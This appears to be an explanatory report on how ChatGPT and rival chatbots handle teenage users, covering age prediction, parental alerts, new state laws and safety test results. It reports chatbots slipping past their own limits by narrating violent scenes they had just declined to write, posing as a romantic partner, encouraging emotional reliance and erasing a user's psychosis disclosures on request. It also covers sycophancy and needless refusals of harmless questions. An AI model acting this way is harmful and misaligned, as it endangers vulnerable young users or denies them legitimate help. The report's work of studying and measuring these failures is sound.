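The chatbot should tell both users that much of the weight a person loses in two days is water, which soon comes back. It can also tell the adult who should not fast, such as people with diabetes or a history of eating disorders, and suggest asking a doctor about any medicines, before leaving the choice to him.

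ChatGPT should not give the teenager a plan. It could tell her plainly that it won't help her skip meals, because she is still growing and strict dieting can lead to an eating disorder. It should ask how she has been eating lately and suggest someone she could talk to, perhaps a school nurse. If she wants to hide the fast from her mother, ChatGPT shouldn't promise to help.

ChatGPT gives both users the same facts and does not approve of the plan just because the user likes it. The answers differ in how much practical help they offer and how actively ChatGPT looks for signs of danger.

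J, who advises companies on youth safety and used to run youth policy at Meta, reports from her own tests of AI models that teenagers use the tone of a refusal to judge whether a system is safe to confide in. A flat refusal may be enough to end the conversation.

Fiction is a harder case. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. Applied strictly, this rule could keep a 16-year-old from getting help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. The January 2026 announcement aims more narrowly to reduce minors' exposure to depictions of self-harm. Under that aim, ChatGPT could help with an essay about the families' feud and Juliet's isolation without describing how anyone dies.

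The teen setting also changes features outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, teenagers see no advertising, and safe search is on by default in OpenAI's web browser. But eligible American teenagers can connect their Apple Health data and medical records, and this feature is on unless a linked parent turns it off. The records could supply the age, weight or medicine that a young user forgets to mention, but they also give the company very sensitive information about a child.

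### Break reminders and alerts to parents

Since July 2026, teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT have received more frequent reminders to take a break, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The teen setting also reminds them regularly that they are talking to an AI. These reminders are easy to dismiss, but a parent can set a firmer limit by linking accounts and setting quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. Parents can also turn off voice mode and control image generation, among other settings.

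Linking also allows OpenAI to alert a parent. It added new kinds of alert during 2026:

| What sets off the alert | Status |
|---|---|
| Signs of acute distress or possible self-harm | Available before 2026 |
| OpenAI deactivates the account over violent threats or acts | Added in July 2026 |
| Certain situations involving eating disorders | Announced in August 2026 |
| OpenAI pauses the account for repeated talk of violence | In development in October 2026 |

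Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI limits the information in an alert. Altman also wrote that the company will try to reach the parents of a minor who has suicidal thoughts and, if it can't, will contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

A parent gets a useful alert only if the accounts are linked, the system detects the crisis and the alert arrives in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of teenage users have a linked parent, the system detects 80% of crises and 90% of alerts arrive soon enough. If these chances are independent, a parent gets a useful alert in about 14% of crises (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9). Perfect detection would raise this only to 18%, whereas doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 29%.

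Torney and Radesky argue that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The families that do link accounts may be the ones that already talk to each other, in which case the alerts would miss many of the teenagers who most need an adult's help.

### Other companies' rules

Other developers have made different choices. The table combines their published rules with changes they announced in 2025 and early 2026, some of which they may since have revised.

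| Product | Minimum age | How the company looks for minors | What happens to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 13, or younger with a parent's supervision | Account age and estimates from behaviour | Stricter content rules |
| Meta AI | 13 | Stated age and age prediction | No flirtation or descriptions of self-harm; access to AI characters paused in January 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 18 | Users confirm they are adults; classifiers look for signs that they are not | Anthropic closes accounts it confirms as minors' |
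| Character.AI | 13 | Its own age model and outside checks | No open-ended chat since November 2025 |

Google has the most data to work with. J reports that in 2025 Google began testing age estimates in the United States based on search history, YouTube viewing and how long an account had existed. Years of viewing history are probably a better guide to someone's age than a week of chatbot conversations, but using them means analysing much more of a person's life.

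Meta tightened its rules in 2025 with measures it called temporary, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The company said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with minors or describe self-harm to them, and would block minors from custom characters that other users had made for sexual role play. It also deleted passages from its internal standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children.

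Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, and The Mainstream reports that the company was also working on a system to detect underage users. A 16-year-old keeps her account with more restrictions if OpenAI identifies her as a minor, but loses it if Anthropic does. This gives her more reason to hide her age from Anthropic, and if she succeeds, she gets a product meant for adults.

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers who don't have a safe product will turn to a less safe one. Her argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants young users. Axios contrasts it with an earlier statement by Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, that social AI companions are unsafe for children because their makers design them to create emotional attachment. A homework assistant is a different product from a simulated girlfriend, and Character.AI's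 decision to end open-ended chat for minors suggests that even a companion company came to see simulated girlfriends as too risky for them.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, California's main law on the subject is SB 243, which took effect in January. It covers "companion chatbots", defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions, because it depends on what a system can do.

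Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator that knows a user is a minor must do three things:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI;
- by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

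For users of every age, the operator must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The act's weak point is that it doesn't define "knows". It is unclear whether an operator "knows" that a user is a minor if its software estimates a 70% chance. A company might avoid the duties altogether by never trying to find out, and would take on more of them if it built a good age-prediction system.

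A second California law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, removes much of this incentive. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin on 1 July. Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. When someone downloads and opens an app, the phone's operating system or app store will send the developer the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), and the law will then treat the developer as knowing it. Operators will need another way to check the age of people who use a chatbot through a web browser. Eichen and Leong report that proposed regulations would accept facial age estimates, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

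*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) also sets defaults that only a parent can change. They limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Turning memory off may also reduce sycophancy, since stored profiles can make a chatbot more agreeable. The law makes an exception for information needed for a child's safety, which would probably let OpenAI keep its safety summaries.

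Operators that admit children must also take reasonable measures against a list of chatbot behaviours. Some of these, such as simulating romantic interest or claiming to have emotions, are similar to behaviours covered by OpenAI's own rules. Two others are especially relevant to bad advice.

One is excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. This comes close to a legal rule against sycophancy, but it covers only the obvious kind. A chatbot could obey the rule and still side with teenagers in every quarrel, if it used the neutral tone of the approving replies in the *Science* experiments.

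The other is attempting to diagnose or treat a child's health problem, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical product. Many children ask AI about their bodies, and it's hard to say where information becomes diagnosis. "Asthma can cause a cough at night" is probably information, and "you have asthma" is probably a diagnosis. "That sounds like asthma, so see a doctor today" is somewhere in between, and a cautious company might stop its chatbot from saying it, even though it may be the most useful answer of the three.

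The change of law may leave a gap in protection for minors because the act, read literally, deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors on 1 January, while most of the new duties start six months later. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force throughout.

Colorado also requires age estimation for conversational AI that is open to the public. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars 12 broad categories of unsafe features for minors. The law also requires providers to offer several ways of checking age, including one that doesn't need a government ID, and to delete the age data afterwards.

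### Is the protection worth the loss of privacy?

The case for age prediction is that children lie when asked for their birth dates, and checking everyone's ID would take far more information from adults. But to find the minority who are minors, a company has to analyse everyone's behaviour, including what they talk about. J warns that this comes close to surveillance, and that collecting less data can make the estimates less accurate and leave younger teenagers undetected. Altman accepts that asking for ID compromises adults' privacy but considers it worthwhile.

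An age bracket from the operating system looks like a better compromise, because the chatbot company learns the bracket without analysing conversations. It fails when a child uses a tablet that a parent set up as an adult's device, and it doesn't solve the problem of web browsers. A company could also apply the children's rules to everyone instead of checking ages, as Adam's Law allows. Adults would then lose some of the freedom Altman wants for them, and the law's default limits would restrict them to two hours a day.

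### Should a chatbot tell a parent?

Unlike a chatbot, parents can sit with a child through the night, lock away medicines and drive to a hospital. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who consult a chatbot about their mental health tell nobody, so an alert may be the only way an adult finds out.

The same secrecy is a reason to be cautious about alerting parents. A teenager who learns that ChatGPT may contact her mother can log out, invent an adult birth date or switch to another chatbot. Jonas's argument about less safe products applies here too. If many teenagers respond this way, alerts could protect the few whose parents hear in time but drive others away from any crisis referral. OpenAI could measure this by explaining the alerts more prominently to some randomly chosen teenagers than to others, then comparing how many in each group later mention distress. A drop would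 show how much less open the alerts make teenagers, though it wouldn't prove that anyone was worse off.

Alerting a parent could put some teenagers in more danger, such as a boy whose father beats him or a girl whose parents would throw her out for being gay. To account for this, Adam's Law lets an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator must not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it does notify one.

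This exception protects only children whose situation the company knows about. "My dad will kill me" is usually a figure of speech, and a child who is afraid of a parent may never mention it to a chatbot. When the home looks unsafe or the signs are unclear, the crisis line is the better first step, because a trained person can ask who at home is safe to tell. Once an operator knows from the conversations that a child has seriously self-harmed, however, the law requires it to notify a parent if practicable, with no matching exception for an unsafe home.

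## How developers test answers to teenagers before release

To test whether a model follows stricter rules for minors, developers usually give it difficult messages and count the answers that break the rules. OpenAI publishes these counts in its system cards, and in August 2026 it added a separate set for users under 18.

### From a rule to a score

Suppose the rule is that the chatbot must not help a minor with extreme dieting. The company first turns this into a written policy precise enough to apply. It has to decide, for example, whether the model may tell a 15-year-old how many calories a runner needs, and whether it may describe a crash diet for a health-class assignment.

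Staff then collect test prompts, and the model answers each one. A second model, the grader, checks whether each answer breaks the policy. Experts should review a sample of the grader's decisions, since a disagreement may mean that the policy is unclear or that the grader misapplied it. The company runs the same prompts on the old and new versions of the model and compares the results. It then tries the new version with some real users and keeps monitoring it after launch.

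OpenAI calls its main measure not_unsafe:

not_unsafe = answers that do not break the policy / answers tested

A score of 0.92 means that 8 of every 100 answers broke the policy. The measure's original name was accurate because the grader checks only for forbidden content. An answer such as "I can't help with that" passes even if it does little to help a frightened teenager. In September 2026 OpenAI renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and extended it to actions the model takes.

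OpenAI runs its standard tests on the model alone, without ChatGPT's classifiers and other safeguards, so ChatGPT may do better than the model does in these tests. OpenAI ran the safety tests in its August card at the lowest reasoning setting to match how most people use the model.

The grader makes mistakes too. If v is the true share of bad answers, m the share of bad answers the grader misses and f the share of good answers it wrongly fails, then

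measured failure rate = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

The table shows the result for an invented grader that misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly fails 1% of good ones.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of failed answers that were fine |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.7% | 3% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 55% |

This grader is roughly accurate when a model does badly, but most of the failures it flags in a very good model are false alarms, and further real improvement would be hard to detect. Scores close to 1 therefore need the most human review.

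### The October 2025 retraining

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts on how it should respond to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. The addendum introduces two tests, one for emotional reliance and one, called "mental health", for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

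| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

On the mental-health test, the share of answers that broke the policy fell from 73% to 7%. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the first figure does not mean that the August model failed 73% of users with delusions.

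Choosing prompts this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails on a random 5% of prompts. If a developer builds a test only from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0 and the second scores about 0.95. In practice, some prompts are hard for any model, so the two models' failures overlap and the effect is smaller. But the effect probably accounts for some of the rise from 0.273.

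On the two self-harm tests, which already existed when the August model came out, failures fell by a little under half, compared with 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated that, overall, answers falling short of its standards became 65 to 80% less common. The retraining clearly helped, but the size of the estimated improvement depends heavily on the test.

OpenAI also had clinicians judge answers directly. In its October 2025 announcement about sensitive conversations, it reported that the clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, which is older than the model in the table. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. When experts differ this often, a grader can hardly match all of them, and some will disagree with a policy that settles the hard cases one way.

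The model's answers to distressed users improved, but it did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%.

OpenAI kept using the not_unsafe measure in its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1, but it changes its policies, prompts and graders over time and warns readers not to compare scores from different cards. A drop in the emotional reliance score from 0.976 in October 2025 to a lower one in August 2026 does not by itself show that ChatGPT got worse.

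### The first scores for under-18s

The August 2026 card includes six tests based on OpenAI's under-18 rules. The prompts come from some of the hardest cases in real use and include deliberate attempts to get around the rules. The table compares the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant with its two replacements, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test for users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
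|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |

All three models did worst on eating disorders. Sol broke the rules in about 19% of its answers on that subject, compared with 36.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the new models and the old ones on these tests.

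The likely reason is a small number of prompts. A simple test of the difference for eating disorders divides it by its standard error:

z = (0.808 − 0.635) / √[(0.808 × 0.192 + 0.635 × 0.365)/n]

Here n is the number of prompts, and by convention a result is significant if z is at least 1.96. With 50 or more prompts, this difference would have met that threshold. OpenAI may therefore have used fewer than 50 or applied a stricter test. Either way, the card alone is weak evidence that the problem got smaller.

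The results in the September card make it more likely that the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, where the earlier models had been weakest. By then, OpenAI had made teen-safety training part of the main training that follows pretraining. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol also beat its predecessor on all six tests. If nothing had really changed and the six results were independent, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. GPT-6 Luna improved on five tests, and its drop on the sixth, self-harm, was not significant.

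OpenAI ran the September tests with its under-18 protections in place. If these included filters outside the model as well as the model's own training, the September scores reflect the finished product more closely than the August scores do, and are even less suitable for comparison across the two cards.

The under-18 scores do not cover teenagers whom age prediction has missed. OpenAI also does not break the scores down by age, so the table would not show whether a model answers questions typical of 13-year-olds less carefully than those typical of 17-year-olds.

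OpenAI tests combinations of text and images for hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but the August card has no image test for eating disorders. A teenager worried about her weight may well send a photograph of herself and ask what to change.

OpenAI also writes the policies, selects the prompts and builds the graders. If it decided that naming a calorie target no longer broke the eating-disorder policy, the score would rise without any change in the model. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the prompts private, because they derive from users' conversations and a developer could train a model on any published prompt. But outsiders cannot tell whether an eating-disorder prompt is an explicit request for a starvation diet or a series of innocent remarks like those of the 15-year-old who skips meals.

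### A simulated user who answers back

In a fixed test, the earlier messages never change, and the grader judges only the chatbot's last answer. In an adversarial user simulation, a second model plays a difficult user and reacts to what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot refuses a request, the simulated user might say it was a joke, claim to be a nurse, or come back to the subject ten messages later. The grader checks every message the chatbot wrote, and the not_unsafe score becomes the share of those messages that do not break the policy.

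| Simulated-user test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

Sol broke the self-harm policy in 9.9% of its messages, three times the June model's 3.3%, and OpenAI found the difference statistically significant. A developer that relied on tests with fixed conversations would have missed the problem. In those tests, Sol scored 0.934 on the ordinary self-harm version, against 0.937 for the June model, and slightly higher than the June model on the under-18 version.

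A score of 0.901 applies to single messages, so the chance of a violation is higher over a whole conversation. If failures were independent, 88% of 20-message conversations would contain at least one violation, compared with 49% for the June model.

Violations probably cluster in some conversations, partly because a simulated user who gets a bad answer is likely to ask for more. If a test had 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each, a score of 0.901 would mean that 1,980 of the 20,000 messages broke the policy. Those messages could be concentrated in a small share of the conversations or spread across many of them.

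| Where the 1,980 violations fall | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|
| Every message of the affected conversations | 99 |
| The second half of the affected conversations | 198 |
| Independently | About 876 |
| Spread as evenly as possible | 1,000 |

The same score could come from a chatbot that fails one user in ten completely or from one that makes about two mistakes with every user. In the first case, the developer needs a way to detect and stop conversations that have gone wrong, while in the second it needs to make the model's ordinary answers safer. Reporting the share of conversations with a violation, and how early the first one came, would distinguish the two cases.

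OpenAI released Sol despite the result. When it tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

There are several possible reasons. Few real users push as hard as a simulated one designed to be difficult, and in live use the product's other safeguards may prevent or catch bad answers. The live trial may also have been too small. If it gave each model to a million people for a week, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% implies that only about 1,500 users of each model would have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the share of these conversations that went badly rose from 2% to 3%, the risk would have grown by half, but there would be only 45 bad conversations instead of 30, a difference that could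 be due to chance.

As with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with the release after a reassuring live trial, despite a warning sign. This time the decision had a better basis, because the trial looked for harmful answers. But OpenAI has not published the trial's size or the rates it found, so outsiders can't judge how reassuring the results were.

In September tests with simulated users, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, with no significant differences. OpenAI therefore had no clear evidence that the smaller GPT-6 models had reversed the decline in performance on self-harm since June.

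The September card also describes tests in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI ran these for self-harm and violence, with and without the safety summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on every set.

### An open test that clinicians have checked

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a test that anyone can run. Alexander, Ward and colleagues (2025), most of them at the mental-health company Spring Health, designed it to measure how safely a chatbot handles users who may be at risk of suicide.

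The test works in three steps. First, a model plays a user with a fixed background and risk level, and talks to the chatbot under test. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it using a guide written by clinicians and academic experts. The program then combines the scores from many conversations into a result for the chatbot.

Fixing the level of risk in advance is useful because the tester then knows the right answer. If the invented user is planning suicide and the chatbot never asks about it, the tester can be certain that the chatbot missed the danger. With a real transcript, nobody may ever learn how serious the danger was.

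The method depends on whether the judge reads conversations as a clinician would. Bentley and colleagues tested this on the same simulated conversations that they used to compare clinicians with one another. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. Both figures discount the agreement that would occur by chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

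If raters would agree half the time by chance, 0.77 corresponds to agreeing on 88.5% of decisions and 0.81 to agreeing on 90.5%.

The higher figure is good evidence that the model can apply this guide to this kind of conversation. It doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus averages out each person's quirks and so is easier to agree with than a single colleague. The clinicians also found the simulated users generally realistic, though a transcript can be believable without being typical of what suicidal users write.

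Because VERA-MH is public, competing developers can run the same test, and outsiders can repeat it after a model update. But a developer can also train its model on the public guide until it produces whatever the judge rewards. VERA-MH also initially covered only suicide risk, so a chatbot could do well on it and still help a 15-year-old plan how to skip dinner.

In September 2026 OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, an open test that more than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped to develop. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most existing tests concentrate on emergencies and use broad criteria, and so leave out everyday stress, difficult relationships and people worried about someone else. In October OpenAI included the test in the system cards for GPT-6.1 Terra and for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, alongside its under-18 and simulated-user tests.

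Tests that cover ordinary unhappiness are closer to what most teenagers ask about than tests focused on suicide. They may also reveal sycophancy better, because much of its harm occurs in conversations that tests focused on emergencies would leave out.

### Ready-made policies for other developers

Many teenagers use chatbots that small companies build on another developer's model. These companies may have no youth-safety staff, and writing a policy that a classifier can apply takes knowledge of both adolescents and AI. In March 2026, OpenAI published teen-safety policies that they can use, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

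OpenAI wrote the policies as prompts. A developer gives a reasoning model one of these policies and the message or answer to be checked, and the model classifies whether that content breaks the policy. One such model is OpenAI's free gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content under whatever written policy it receives. A company can run the check during a conversation, to block an answer before the user sees it, or afterwards, to find out how often its chatbot fails. Developers can change a policy by editing its text, without training a new classifier.

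The first six policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods and services. None covers suicide and self-harm or emotional reliance, although OpenAI tests its own models on both for under-18s. The outside organisation everyone.ai, which advised on the policies, has since written a first policy on exclusivity and overreliance.

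A classifier can recognise a graphic scene from a single message, but emotional reliance is harder to detect that way. A reply such as "I'm always here for you" may be kind on a bad evening but harmful if the chatbot sends a hundred like it in a month. Mathilde Cerioli, everyone.ai's chief scientist, called content policies a first step towards examining how a model's behaviour shapes risks to young people over time.

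Common Sense Media also advised OpenAI. Its head of AI assessments, Robbie Torney, welcomed the policies as a minimum standard that others could adapt. OpenAI describes them as a starting point and says they omit some of its internal rules. OpenAI published no error rates for the policies, so a company that adopts them still has to test how often they miss harmful answers or block harmless ones.

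### What Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed

Other developers' published results overlap only partly with OpenAI's. Anthropic, for example, does not admit minors, so its tests are not specific to teenagers. In a December 2025 report on users' well-being, it said that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1. It also had the models continue real conversations that older versions had begun, which is harder because the model has to change the direction an earlier one set. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

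These figures from Anthropic are based on whole scenarios, whereas OpenAI's simulated-user scores are based on messages, so a chatbot that scores 86% on Anthropic's measure could easily be safer than one that scores 0.901 on OpenAI's.

Google reported in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety. The card gives neither the thresholds nor a failure rate, so readers can't tell from it how difficult the test was.

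Some of Meta's internal test results became public through New Mexico's lawsuit over the safety of children on the company's platforms. At the trial in February 2026, Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for the state about a Meta report from June 2025. The report described red-teaming of a chatbot, in which testers tried to draw out bad behaviour. The chatbot broke Meta's rules in about two-thirds of the tests on child sexual exploitation and about 55% of those on suicide and self-harm.

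Meta replied that it never launched the product in that form because the tests had revealed these problems. If so, the testing worked as intended, and the rates are weak evidence of what teenagers encountered on Instagram or WhatsApp. Red-teaming results also depend on how skilled and persistent the testers are. The 55% rate therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 9.9% for self-harm, which comes from a different kind of test and counts single messages.

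The results still matter because a large developer had measured serious failures that the public would probably not have heard of without the lawsuit. Companies choose which of their tests to publish, and a developer with poor results has a reason to publish none. OpenAI's detailed tables, including the unflattering ones, make its faults easier to see than those of a company that reports only that its model passed.

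### How many harmless questions does the model refuse?

A chatbot that refused every question about food would score a perfect 1 on the eating-disorder test. But if teenagers asked it 1,000 questions about food, of which 50 were risky, it would also refuse the 950 harmless ones. Developers therefore also have to measure how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
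| not_unsafe on the risky questions | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe answers | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless questions refused | 2% | 20% |
| Needless refusals | 19 | 190 |

Model B looks much safer in a system card. It gives 4 fewer unsafe answers but 171 more needless refusals. Some of the refused users may be teenagers who were working up to a more serious question. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 4 answers were and where the refused teenagers went next.

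OpenAI measured both safety and helpfulness for its GPT-6 models and reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. This is a better result than a high safety score alone because the models are unlikely to have become safer just by refusing more.

However, OpenAI did not report the comparison separately for teenagers, and the stricter rules make needless refusals more likely for them than for adults. A developer could check for these refusals by pairing each hard prompt with a similar but harmless one. For example, it could pair a prompt from a teenager who wants to skip dinner to lose weight with one from a runner who asks whether to eat before an evening race. A model that can distinguish the two should handle both well rather than refuse both to avoid the subject.

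## What outside testers found when they posed as teenagers

Outside testers, who can't see a developer's test prompts or internal policies, can open an account, give a teenager's age and write what a troubled teenager might write. This tests the finished product, including features such as parental alerts that testing the model alone would miss.

The largest test of this kind is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute published on 7 October. The Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts from 13 July to 17 August, the day before OpenAI launched the teen version. It ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts from 25 August to 28 September. The testers used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers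 off it until the company could offer them a safe version.

### What held up and what didn't

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play in the main set of prompts, before and after the launch. It generally did not explain methods of self-harm or write starvation diets. In one conversation about an eating disorder, it declined to name a minimum number of calories, refused to help the girl hide her behaviour from her mother, and recognised her physical symptoms as dangerous. It also repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician.

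Other limits were easier to get past. ChatGPT would say it wouldn't play out a violent scene, then narrate the scene in the next sentence. It turned down a tester who wanted to kiss it, but when another asked whether it was cheating on her, it answered as if it were her partner.

The Institute also ran 168 prompts about friendship and growing up on accounts registered as 13 and 17. Most answers were much the same as before the launch, despite OpenAI's new rule that ChatGPT should not imply it has feelings. It still named a favourite colour ("Probably deep blue"), which is fairly harmless. Its answer was more worrying when a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much. It acknowledged their concern, then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult about a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but it rarely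 did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

The answers were about half as long after the launch. Their reading level on the same mental-health prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. The testers found no difference between the answers that 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds received.

### Fewer hotlines, and one referral in four missed

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts should be answered with a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what each answer to those 201 prompts contained.

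| What the answer contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute's headline, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the fourth row. After the launch, 26% of answers contained none of the three resources, compared with 23% before. That difference is about six answers and could easily be chance. A rough significance test gives a z of 0.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The declines in mentions of hotlines and professionals just pass the threshold, with z at 2.2 and 2.1. However, the test treats every answer as independent, and answers within one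 conversation are not. So there is fair evidence that ChatGPT named fewer kinds of help in each answer after the launch, but very little evidence that it failed to name any more often.

Only 6% of answers after the launch failed to mention a trusted adult, so at least 20 of the 26 percentage points must be answers that mentioned one but named no hotline, professional or medical service. That might be enough for a teenager who gets on well with the school nurse, but it is much less useful to one who is afraid of his father and trusts no other adult.

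The decline in hotlines was very uneven.

| Subject of the prompt | Named a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

In both periods, 88% of answers about suicide and self-harm named at least one of the three resources. The Institute requires 95% for its most serious categories of harm, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. It also offered unneeded crisis resources in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD, and a teenager who sees a hotline under every answer may stop reading the hotline information.

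OpenAI disputes that referrals declined. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's statement that its own, larger data show hotline resources appearing more often for users under 18 in the period studied. Both sides could be right, because the result depends on what teenagers ask about. If half of the relevant messages concerned suicide and self-harm and half concerned depression, the Institute's rates would mean that hotline referrals fell from about 76% to 40%. If the other half concerned substance use instead of depression, referrals would have risen from 46% to about 68%. The number of hotlines shown could also have grown because more teenagers were using ChatGPT. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing rates for each subject.

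Even if the decline is real, the teen setting may not have caused it. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of the new setting from the effect of any change to the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models in August, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in OpenAI's own tests with simulated users. The new model is a plausible cause of at least part of the decline.

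A larger change was that most answers no longer contained a question. Before the launch, virtually every answer to the 201 prompts had one, often to check something such as whether the user felt faint at that moment. Afterwards, 13% did. In the Oxford study of health advice, people often left out the most important symptom, which a chatbot is unlikely to find out about unless it asks.

Common Sense Media also describes two failures in conversations about psychosis. One tester wrote about hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then told ChatGPT it was all a joke and asked it to forget everything. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, although it did suggest talking to an adult. In another conversation, where the user reported four days without sleep, ChatGPT showed two answers and asked which one the user preferred. Developers train chatbots on comparisons like this, and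 a person losing touch with reality may well prefer the answer that agrees with the delusion.

### A 13-year-old in an adult account

To test age prediction, the Institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 conversations, mentioning puberty, summer camp, middle-school homework, needing a parent's permission and similar topics. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT responded to the stated age, and *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a reply that began "At 13". Yet none of the accounts moved to the teen setting.

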